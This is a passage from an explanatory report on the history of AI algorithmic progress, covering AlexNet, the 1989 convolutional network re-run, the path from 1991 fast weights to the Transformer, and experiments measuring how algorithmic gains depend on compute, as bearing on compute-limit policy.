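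Krizhevsky and colleagues also changed the network's units and how they trained it. Rectifiers, whose output is either positive or zero, replaced units with the S-shaped tanh curve. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small network reached a given training error six times faster with rectifiers than with tanh. Dropout, which was new in 2012, switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. It roughly doubled the training time, but without it the network memorised too much of the training set. Randomly cropping and mirroring the images also reduced memorisation; without this, they would have needed a much smaller network, even with 1.2 million images.

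### A jump of three to six years

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compared AlexNet's 16.4% result with earlier progress and found it 3 years ahead of the trend in the error rate, 4 years ahead on a logarithmic scale, and 6 years ahead on the reciprocal of the error rate. The last two scales are probably fairer, since cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. All three figures fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity.

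But the earlier trend consists of a single step, from 2010 to 2011. If that improvement had been half as large, all three figures would have more than doubled. By 2012 the contest had run for too few years to show whether AlexNet was a discontinuity in image recognition as a whole.

The error rate fell by at most 11% of its value from 2010 to 2011, and by at least 39% in 2012. By 2015, according to the epilogue to the 2017 reprint, better hardware, deeper networks and many technical improvements had reduced it by another factor of three, or about 31% a year. That brought it to about 5%, close to the 5.1% that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* cites for the better of two human annotators. So 2012 was a jump followed by several years of much faster progress than before. The older methods had stalled at around 26%, so AlexNet did not simply bring forward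 gains that they were about to make.

The result was less abrupt for anyone following convolutional networks. These networks had been getting larger since 1989 and had already won on smaller tests of object recognition in 2011. The change seemed sudden on ImageNet because no such network had topped that contest before. Some researchers at the workshop where Krizhevsky's team presented the result wondered whether it would carry over to other tasks, such as locating objects within a picture. Other groups showed within a year or two that it did.

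### The 1989 network on a modern laptop

In March 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a re-run of the 1989 experiment, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The original digits appear to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the original 16 by 16 pixels and used the same numbers of training and test examples. He also had to guess a few details, such as how two of the layers were connected. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turns his re-run into a set of programming lessons.

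Training had taken three days in 1989. On a MacBook Air, it took about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster, without using the laptop's graphics processor. A powerful data-centre GPU was slower than the laptop because the network was far too small to make full use of it. Karpathy then added modern methods one at a time while keeping the network about the same size.

| Version | Errors in 2,007 | Error rate |
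|---|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Re-run with the 1989 method | 82 | 4.09% |
| Plus a modern loss function | 87 | 4.38% |
| Plus a modern rule for adjusting weights (AdamW) | 72 | 3.59% |
| Plus shifting the images by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
| Plus dropout and rectifiers | 32 | 1.59% |
| Plus about seven times as much training data | 24 | 1.25% |
| 1989 method with the extra data only | 54 | 2.74% |

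Modern methods therefore removed about 60% of the errors without a larger network or any new data. The extra data alone removed about a third of the errors, but only 8 of the remaining 32 once the modern methods were in place. So there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Of the 58 errors removed in total, modern methods account for between 30 and 50 and data for between 8 and 28, depending on which is added first. Differences of a few errors are also within chance, and Karpathy saw the test results as he chose what to try, which may make the final figures look slightly too good.

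Faster hardware alone achieved almost nothing, since training the original network for longer hardly helped. But most of the improvements used more compute. With all the modern methods, training would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. The run with extra data would have taken the Sun workstation about three months, because it showed the network about 30 times as many examples as the original run. So even if LeCun's group had been given 50,000 labelled digits in 1989, the group would have struggled to use them all.

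Karpathy did not train a larger network, but he had run out of easy improvements at this size and expected that further large gains would need one. If so, even someone in 1989 who knew the methods of 2022 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make much more progress. Several important later inventions, including layer normalization, mostly help much larger networks. A miniature Transformer did worse than the convolutional network.

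### How much to credit to compute, data and later ideas

The re-run suggests that better ideas mattered most, but it kept the network the same size and used an easy task. AlexNet succeeded on a hard task with a network more than 6,000 times larger. Its layer sizes imply about 720 million connections, around 2,100 times as many as in LeNet-5, and its training involved 90 times as many image presentations. At LeNet-5's training speed, the 1998 processor would have taken more than a thousand years to complete one run.

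The fastest supercomputer of the late 1990s, ASCI Red, could have done the arithmetic for the training run in about five days at full efficiency. The run needed roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and ASCI Red could perform about 10^12 a second. But no university group could have booked such a machine for the dozens of trial runs that a new design needs, and there was no set of a million labelled photographs to train on.

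So data was a second missing input, at least as clearly as compute was. In their epilogue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient". A network with 60 million weights would have memorised a training set of a few tens of thousands of pictures. But ImageNet was already available for the 2010 and 2011 contests, and hand-designed methods gained little from it. The big improvement came when somebody combined the data with graphics cards and a convolutional network.

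The contribution of the later ideas is harder to judge. Krizhevsky and colleagues measured some of the smaller ones on the 2010 images. Balancing the strength of neighbouring units lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, and overlapping the pooling blocks lowered it by 0.3. AlexNet would still have been far ahead of the runner-up without these two techniques. Rectifiers mainly saved time, and a few more years of faster chips might have provided the same six-fold saving. Dropout is the best candidate for an idea that had to be invented first, but the paper gives no error rate for the full network without it.

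A competent programmer could have built a working convolutional network from the 1989 papers, as Karpathy's re-run confirms, but not from Fukushima's 1980 paper alone. The network that won in 2012 was recognisably the same algorithm with a few useful additions. By these standards, convolutional networks were an idea overhang for about 20 years. The overhang ended only three years after ImageNet was released and five years after CUDA.

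The need for data complicates the case for limiting chips. Li's group built ImageNet by searching the web and paying people to label pictures, which takes very little computing power. Restricting graphics cards in 2009 would probably have delayed AlexNet, but labelled photographs and published designs would have kept accumulating, and whoever was first allowed to use enough chips could have drawn on both.

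## Attention and the Transformer, from 1991 to 2017

Eight researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind current language models, in June 2017. Its central operation, attention, had been used in translation programs since 2014, and a simpler relative of attention had been published in 1991. The delay was therefore three years counting from 2014, or about 25 counting from 1991. A shortage of computing power explains very little of the shorter delay. It would have ruled out a Transformer in 1991, but by the time computers were fast enough, the people who built one arrived at it through a different line of research.

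### Attention on three words

Attention updates a network's description of each word using the other words in the text. Each word starts as a list of numbers. The network multiplies that list by three grids of learned weights to get three new lists. The query describes what would help to interpret the word, the key describes what the word can contribute to others, and the value is the contribution itself. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write the whole operation as:

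Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. Softmax turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of that word's results.

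Take the phrase "the river bank", and suppose that the first entry of each value stands for water and the second for money. (The entries in a trained network rarely have such tidy meanings.)

| Word | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (5, 5) |

For "bank", the calculation goes as follows:

1. Compare its query with each key. The scores are 0 for "the", 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2 for "river" and 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for "bank" itself.
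2. Divide by √2, which gives 0, 1.41 and 0.71.
3. Apply softmax. The powers of e are 1, 4.11 and 2.03, which add up to 7.14, so the weights are 0.14, 0.58 and 0.28.
4. Blend the values: 0.14 × (0, 0) + 0.58 × (10, 0) + 0.28 × (5, 5) = (7.2, 1.4).

The vector for "bank" started with equal parts water and money and ended with mostly water. The same steps give (5.0, 1.7) for "the" and (7.5, 0.8) for "river".

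Dividing by √d matters when the lists are long. If the entries are random, the typical score grows with √d, and large scores push softmax into a range where its slope is almost zero, the same problem the sigmoid caused in deep networks. The base model, the smaller of the two Transformers in the 2017 paper, has 64 entries per query, so it divides by 8. Each layer runs eight attention operations in parallel, with different learned weights. Attention ignores word order, so the network also adds to each word a pattern of numbers that depends on the word's position.

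### All the words at once

A recurrent network processes a text in order. At each word, it combines the new word with its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises everything so far. The state after word 100 depends on the state after word 99, so the program must compute the states in sequence, however many processors it has. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, is a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps. The gates help error signals persist over many steps, but an LSTM must still process the text one word at a time.

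In attention, no score depends on any other, so a chip can calculate all nine scores for "the river bank" at once, and then all three outputs. A recurrent network processes words in order, so it makes poor use of chips that are good at parallel work, as Google Research's announcement, *Transformer*, explains. Attention also connects any two words directly, whereas in a recurrent network, information about the first word has to survive every step in between. Parallel calculation helps mainly in training, when the program already has the whole text. A Transformer still writes new text one piece at a time.

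The drawback is the number of scores. Three words need nine, a thousand words need a million and two thousand need four million, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. A recurrent network only does twice as much, but each of its steps multiplies the hidden state by a large grid of weights. Vaswani and colleagues compare the costs as roughly n²d operations for an attention layer and nd² for a recurrent one, where n is the number of words and d is now the length of the list for each word. The base Transformer has lists of 512 numbers:

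| Words in the text | Attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | 13 million |
| 512 | 134 million | 134 million |
| 8,000 | 33 billion | 2.1 billion |

Translation programs work on single sentences, so in 2017 attention needed less computation than recurrent networks, as well as being more parallel. The amount of computation became a problem later, when developers wanted models to read whole books.

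### Fast weights in 1991

Recurrent networks store short-term memories in the activity of their units. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed storing them in weights instead, because a network has many more weights than units. In this design, a slow network learns by backpropagation, and its outputs change the weights of a second, fast network at every time step. In one version, the slow network has a FROM output for each sending unit of the fast network and a TO output for each receiving unit. Each fast weight changes according to the product of its FROM and TO values.

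Both tests were tiny, with three fast weights each. In one, the fast network had to switch on its output the first time event B occurred after event A, however long the gap. The system learned this within 800 time steps using the product rule. In the other, the system had to remember which of three parking slots held a driver's car. This test used a simpler rule, in which the slow network had a separate output for each fast weight. A journal version, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, followed in 1992.

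The published design works, at least on a small scale. A modern re-creation, cybertronai's *fast-weights-unknown-delay*, trained a slow network of 917 weights to recall four binary digits after 5 to 30 distracting inputs. The network learned to do this without errors in about three seconds on a laptop, helped by a modern training rule and an explicit gate on what the network stores.

### From a translation problem to the Transformer

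Attention in its modern form came out of machine translation. Early translation networks used one recurrent network to compress a sentence into a single list of numbers and another to write the translation from that list. A single list could not represent long sentences well. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list for each source word. For every word it wrote, the second network took a weighted average of these lists, with weights from a softmax. A small neural network calculated the scores that the softmax turned into weights, whereas the Transformer calculates them as dot products of queries and keys.

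Attention raised the BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. A network with attention trained on sentences of up to 30 words beat a network without it trained on sentences of up to 50. After longer training, the attention network reached 28.5, still below the 33.3 scored by Moses, an established system that pieced translations together from phrases. On sentences without rare words, however, the network scored slightly higher than Moses, at 36.2 to 35.6. The standard training run took about five days.

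Bahdanau and colleagues kept the recurrent networks. Jakob Uszkoreit of Google later proposed dropping them and relying on attention alone, which met with some scepticism. The results on English to German justified it:

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent translator (2016) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Convolutional translator (2017) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Best earlier single network (2017) | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
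| Best earlier group of networks (2017) | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Base Transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Big Transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On English to German, the base Transformer beat systems that had used between 3 and 23 times as much compute. On English to French it scored below its rivals, and only the big version won. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 times. That estimate relies on comparisons with groups of networks, which use much more compute to gain a point or two. Comparison with the best earlier single network on English to German implies a gain of at least 6 times. By either estimate, developers were already training worse designs with more compute than the Transformer needed.

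### How much of the Transformer was there in 1991

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that the product rule of 1991 amounts to attention without the softmax. Ba, Hinton and others had noted a link between fast weights and attention in 2016.

The fast weights form a grid, W, that starts at zero. For each word, the program multiplies every entry of the value (TO) by every entry of the key (FROM) and adds the products to the grid. It then multiplies the grid by the query to get the output:

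W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, and y_t = W_t q_t

In the river example, "the" adds nothing because its key is zero. "River" adds 20 to the top left cell, and "bank" adds 5 to both cells in the right-hand column. The finished grid has rows (20, 5) and (0, 5), and multiplying it by the query for "bank", (1, 1), gives (25, 5). Attention without softmax or division by √d uses the raw scores 0, 2 and 1 as weights, which gives 2 × (10, 0) + 1 × (5, 5) = (25, 5). The two results are always equal because the query can be applied before or after the sum without changing the answer.

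The grid stays the same size however long the text is, so the computation grows only in proportion to length. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues reached the same form in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) by simplifying the Transformer. Their version produced very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster.

The equivalence covers a single operation, and even there the 1991 system differed in several ways:

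- It had no softmax. If all the scores for "bank" were five times as large, the linear form would still favour "river" over "bank" by two to one, while softmax would favour it by about 34 to one. Softmax can therefore pick out one word among thousands.
- It did not divide by a total, so outputs can grow as the text gets longer.
- The fast network received the ordinary input, with no separately learned query.
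- A squashing function kept each fast weight between 0 and 1 in the experiments, and the equivalence only holds without it.

A fixed grid also has limited room. If each key has d entries, at most d keys can be orthogonal to one another, and any further key interferes with those already stored. Softmax attention avoids this interference by storing every key and value separately, so it needs more memory and computation.

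These differences matter in current models. According to *Every Attention Matters* (2025), linear attention does about as well as softmax attention on most tasks but is worse at retrieving specific items from a text. The paper's models therefore combine the two, with four or seven linear layers for every softmax layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such hybrids, the softmax layers look up the information and the linear layers help build the query. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that leading models now use hybrids. It also reports that linear attention becomes faster than softmax attention only at lengths of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but nobody in 1991 was training networks on texts that long.

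Schmidhuber claims more than the equivalence. *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026) calls the fast-weight system "the first kind of Transformer" and points out that compute was then millions of times more expensive. *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter reply by akmaier, accepts the mathematics but argues that the 2017 combination of parts, which made attention work on real text, was an important contribution of its own. That seems fair. Schmidhuber deserves credit for linear attention, but "Transformer" normally means the whole design, and the fast-weight system lacked most of it.

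### Training a Transformer on older computers

In May 1991 Intel unveiled the Touchstone Delta at the California Institute of Technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Unveil Supercomputer at Caltech* (1991) reported that it was said to be the world's fastest computer. The supercomputer ranking TOP500 lists its speed on a standard test as 13.9 billion FLOP/s. At that speed, the 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP used to train the base Transformer would take about seven and a half years. The figure for 2005 is the speed of IBM's BlueGene/L in TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), and the figures for graphics cards come from Vaswani and colleagues.

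| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Base Transformer | Big Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchstone Delta, 1991 | 1.39 × 10^10 | 7.5 years | 52 years |
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 3.3 hours | 23 hours |
| One K40 graphics card, 2013 | 3.7 × 10^12 | 10 days | 72 days |
| Eight P100 graphics cards, 2017 | 7.6 × 10^13 | 12 hours | 3.5 days |

Caltech used the Delta for seven years, according to the Computer History Museum's *Touchstone Delta*, which is less time than the training run would have needed. By 2005, the fastest computer in the world could have trained the base model more quickly than Google's eight cards did in 2017. But it belonged to a US weapons laboratory, and few language researchers could have used it. By the time Bahdanau and colleagues published, a single graphics card could have trained the model in ten days.

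These times are rough, because the figure of 3.3 × 10^18 is the speed of the chips multiplied by the training time, which includes unused capacity. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per weight for each token, gives an estimate of about 10^18 for the arithmetic itself. The older machines would have wasted capacity too, and the Delta probably more than most. Its 8.2 gigabytes of memory were enough in total for the 65 million weights and the extra numbers that training needs. But that memory was spread over 512 processors, with about 16 megabytes each, and the weights alone take up about 260 megabytes. The processors would have spent much of their time exchanging data, and someone would first have had to write the software for it.

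Training text was another obstacle in 1991. The base model was trained on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues used 850 million words of parallel text, more than 40% of it from the web, which was only just opening to the public in 1991. Some parallel text did exist then, and IBM researchers were already building translation programs from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament.

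The estimate also covers only one run. Vaswani and colleagues report results for 20 versions of their network, and training the 19 other than the big model would have taken the Delta around 140 years. A researcher in 1991 would have started with something much smaller. The Delta could have run an experiment with a hundredth of the base model's compute in about four weeks, but LSTMs are more efficient than Transformers at small scales, so the result might well have counted against the idea.

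### A short wait and a long one

A competent programmer could have built a small memory network from the 1991 paper, but not a Transformer. Besides softmax and learned queries, the 2017 design depended on supporting techniques developed in the few years before it. Dropout dates from 2012 and the training rule Adam from 2014. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, date from 2015 in this form. Layer normalization appeared in July 2016, only eleven months before the Transformer. Attention was usable from 2014, so the main things missing for the next three years were these techniques and the willingness to give up recurrent networks.

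The 1991 idea also did not come back into use when hardware caught up. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) cites the LSTM but no work on fast weights, and researchers had developed attention in 2014 to handle long sentences in translation. The connection between fast weights and attention became widely known only in 2021, after researchers had also reinvented linear attention. The long wait is therefore weak evidence for an idea overhang. Limited compute would have prevented a Transformer in the 1990s, but faster computers alone did not lead anyone to build one from the 1991 paper.

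Whether the Transformer was a sudden advance depends on which earlier record we compare it with. The best score for a single network on English-to-German translation rose by 1.4 points between September 2016 and January 2017. At that pace, the Transformer's gain of 2.4 points would have taken about seven months instead of the five it took. But the best score for a group of networks had risen by only 0.06 points in the eight months to May 2017, and at that pace the Transformer's lead of 2 points would have taken more than twenty years. Eight months is too short to establish a trend, so the 2017 result is poor evidence of a discontinuity.

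Limits on compute could have delayed this reinvention as well. Researchers learned that a single list of numbers was too small to represent a long sentence by training full-size translation networks, whose quality fell as sentences got longer. With much less compute, they would probably have discovered the problem later, even though a partial solution had been published in 1991.

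## Experiments on how an algorithm's advantage changes with compute

The Transformer's disadvantage against LSTMs at small scales is one example of an algorithm's value depending on compute. In recent years, several groups have measured this dependence by training old and new language models with different amounts of compute. Developers under a compute limit keep the full benefit of better algorithms if those algorithms help equally at every scale, but they lose much of it if the benefit grows with scale. The experiments suggest that the benefits of the most valuable ideas have grown with scale. However, the main experiments were at least ten thousand times smaller than the training runs they are meant to explain.

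### Parallel lines and steeper lines

A language model's loss falls predictably as its training compute rises. It never reaches zero, because nobody can predict every next word, so researchers estimate a floor and subtract it. The remaining excess loss roughly follows a power law:

L − E = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, E is its floor and C is the compute. On a graph with logarithmic scales, L − E plotted against C is a straight line, with A setting its height and α its steepness. An algorithm that lowers A without changing α moves the line to the left, so it saves the same factor of compute at every point and is scale-neutral. An algorithm that raises α makes the line steeper, so its compute-equivalent gain grows with scale.

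In this invented example, the old method needs 10,000 times more compute to halve its excess loss. One improvement shifts the line of loss against compute, so that the method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute. Another makes the line steeper, so that halving the excess loss takes only 1,000 times more compute.

| Excess loss | Old method (FLOP) | With the parallel shift | With the steeper line |
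|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^12 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| 2 | 10^16 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^19 | 10^18 |
| 0.5 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^21 |

A researcher with 10^15 FLOP measures a gain of 10 from each improvement. At an excess loss of 0.5, the steeper method's gain is 1,000, while the other improvement's is still 10. Below 10^12 FLOP, the steeper method does worse than the old one.

### Taking a Transformer apart

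Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula of this type to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The total gain over the period was about 22,000-fold. They preferred a formula in which better algorithms shift the line without changing its slope, but versions with changing slopes fitted almost as well, so we can't tell from the historical data which is right.

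In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one part at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the network then needed.

| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's main calculation | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
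| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes | The wave patterns of 2017 | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine schedule for step sizes | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, gives a predicted total gain of 21.7-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the finished Transformer directly with an LSTM, they measured a 7.9-fold gain. For four changes made after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain 1.33-fold. They suggest the analogy of a modern car with a Model T engine, which may run worse than the Model T did because the other parts no longer suit the engine. Testing parts one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

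The experiments could not cover every improvement at this size. Published estimates for mixture of experts (a factor of about 2), better data (about 3) and better ways of cutting text into tokens (about 1.6) bring the total to 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Two changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs in a range of sizes up to about 20 million weights, and Transformers up to about 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. According to the fitted lines, ten times as much compute cuts the excess loss by about 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

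The Transformer's steeper slope came with its basic design. Removing the parts added in the seven years after 2017 barely changed it. Training with plain gradient descent also gave about the same slope as training with AdamW.

The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing a compute budget between the size of a network and the amount of text it is trained on. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the network. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a network 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that network size and training text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute.

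Switching from the 2020 rule requires only a different ratio, not a new invention. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the switch gains nothing at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 1.2 at 10^20, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. The 2020 rule was wrong partly because it was fitted to small models, where the error did little harm. Nobody knows how many developers followed the rule, so the historical gain may have been smaller than the formula gives.

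Gundlach and colleagues extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with the 2020 rule | 352 |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| All scale-neutral changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because gains multiply, credit is divided on a logarithmic scale, with 88% of the total going to the two scale-dependent changes and 72% to the Transformer alone. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The gap could reflect better data, untested innovations or errors in the slopes.

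At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations bring only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law (a doubling of chip performance every two years) would give. The difference between 20 and 3,360 is the closest anyone has come to measuring an idea overhang. A developer who knew every method of 2023 but had only 10^16 FLOP would have needed more compute to get most of their benefit.

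### How far the lines can be trusted

Much depends on whether the measured trends continue at larger amounts of compute. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026 about an earlier version of the results, described applying them to frontier models as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". An advantage that grows between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP might level off by 10^20 FLOP.

The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes 25% larger or smaller, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which is too uncertain to confirm the figure of 22,000. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total throughout that range, so the ranking of the changes is more certain than their estimated sizes.

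The comparison may also understate how well the LSTM scales, because researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Better settings might have steepened the LSTM's line. Similarly, plain gradient descent had a reputation for working badly with Transformers until researchers found settings that closed much of the gap.

Other evidence suggests that scale plays an even bigger role. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that found larger gains, which grow with compute. One found a gain of 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found 20x at 10^20 FLOP. The two papers disagree about the size of the gain. But if mixture of experts is counted as a scale-dependent change, the share of such changes rises from 88% to about 97%, even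 with the gain left at 2x.

### A test on two small models

Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the question from a policy perspective in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sorted well-known techniques into two groups by reading the original papers, and estimated a gain for each.

| Technique | Group | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Scale-dependent | 20–50 |
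| Mixture of experts | Scale-dependent | 7–11 |
| Sparse attention (each word looks at only some of the others) | Scale-dependent | 4.8–7 |
| Multi-query attention | Scale-dependent | 1, but much faster writing |
| Rotary position codes | Scale-neutral | 1.7 |
| Layer normalization | Scale-neutral | 1.67 |
| FlashAttention (the same arithmetic with less moving of data) | Scale-neutral | 1, but 2–4 times faster |

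They then trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and they calculated the gain using training steps instead of FLOP.

| Technique | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
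| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position codes | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

As predicted, the two scale-dependent techniques hurt the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one. But the supposedly scale-neutral techniques lost about half their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. The often-quoted figure of 3.5 therefore applies only to the smaller model. Full training takes about 600,000 steps, so part of the gain may have come from getting the networks through the early stages faster.

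The reported gain of 0.96 for sparse attention is also hard to reconcile with the losses. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, against 3.54 for the basic model, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's own definition. The experiment used only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart in compute, so it can illustrate the distinction between the groups but not establish a trend.

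### Multi-query attention

Some techniques are useful only in large models because small models do not have the problem these techniques solve. When a Transformer generates text, it stores keys and values for all the earlier words. Each layer has several attention operations, called heads, that run in parallel, and each head normally stores its own set of keys and values. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, proposed that all the heads in a layer share one set.

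The original base Transformer would need about 0.6 megabytes to store the keys and values for a 50-word sentence, which is negligible. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, would need nearly 10 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. Sharing one set of keys and values among all the heads in a layer reduces that to about 0.1 gigabytes, so one chip can serve many more users at once.

In Shazeer's translation tests, sharing barely changed quality and did not speed up training. Google adopted it in PaLM, a very large model from 2022, and other developers followed. Henry Josephson, a co-author of the Chicago study, wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter that the benefits were not obvious at first because the early tests used small models, where memory was not a major concern.

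When Shazeer published multi-query attention, he reported a twelvefold speed-up in generating text, from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token. But few developers then had models big enough, or enough users, for this to matter much. The method needed no later inventions, so it fits the definition of an idea overhang well, though the delay was only about three years. It mainly makes models cheaper to run, not more capable.

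### Mixture of experts, from 1991

A mixture of experts divides part of a network into several smaller networks, the experts, and adds a gate that sets how much each one contributes. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the idea in 1991. In current models, the gate sends each token to only a few experts. If a layer has eight experts of 100 million weights each and the gate selects one, the layer can store knowledge in 800 million weights but computes with only 100 million of them for each token.

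The 1991 design ran every expert on every training example, so it did not have this saving. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues showed how to run only a few experts per token in a very large network. Developers then worked out how to spread the experts across many chips and keep the gate from sending everything to the same few experts. Google's Switch Transformer, published in 2021, had 7 billion weights but used no more arithmetic per token than an ordinary model with 200 million, and it trained about seven times faster than that model.

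Mixture of experts offers little benefit on a single small computer. The gate adds computation, each expert sees too few examples to specialise, and all the weights take up memory even when most are idle. Sanderson and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because their models were too small. The idea had to wait so long after 1991 because nobody had hardware on which it would have been useful, and because the version that eventually proved useful depended on inventions from 2017 and later.

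### Why the two studies stress different things

Sanderson and colleagues stress that hardware restrictions cannot stop all progress, while Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow it. Both can be true, because the gain of 1.8 or 3.5 found by Sanderson's group is enough to show that some progress would continue with fixed hardware, while Gundlach's group found that most past progress had depended on growing compute.

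Both groups found that the largest gains came from scale-dependent algorithms. Josephson put their share of the cumulative gain at perhaps 99%. The training compute of notable models has been growing about 4.1 times a year, so even a 3.5-fold gain is smaller than one year of that growth. A compute limit that left developers with only scale-neutral improvements would greatly reduce their progress.

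Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers under a compute limit might also fail to recognise which scale-dependent ideas are worth saving for later. Tom Davidson, who helped develop the measure of compute-equivalent gain, has replied that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer training runs are at frontier scale.

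Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips, far more than most researchers have ever had. This seems to be the stronger argument for strict limits, since a cap at 10^16 FLOP would hide most of the Transformer's advantage. The argument is weaker for a cap near today's frontier, because researchers could still run experiments that reveal an algorithm's advantage, and could accumulate ideas whose value they already knew.

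### Better data as the rival explanation

Almost all the innovations in these experiments were changes to the network or to how it learns. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the main cause of progress is better training data. The Chinese model Qwen3 has practically the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it written by other models. Millidge offers the claim as a judgement from experience and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with equal compute.

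Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Because loss on different data sets is not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Newer data gave a gain of 12 and newer designs a gain of 3.7.

Multiplied together, these would make 44, but the measured improvement when both changed was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. That is barely more than the improvement from changing the data alone. The improvements overlapped, as they did in the MIT experiments.

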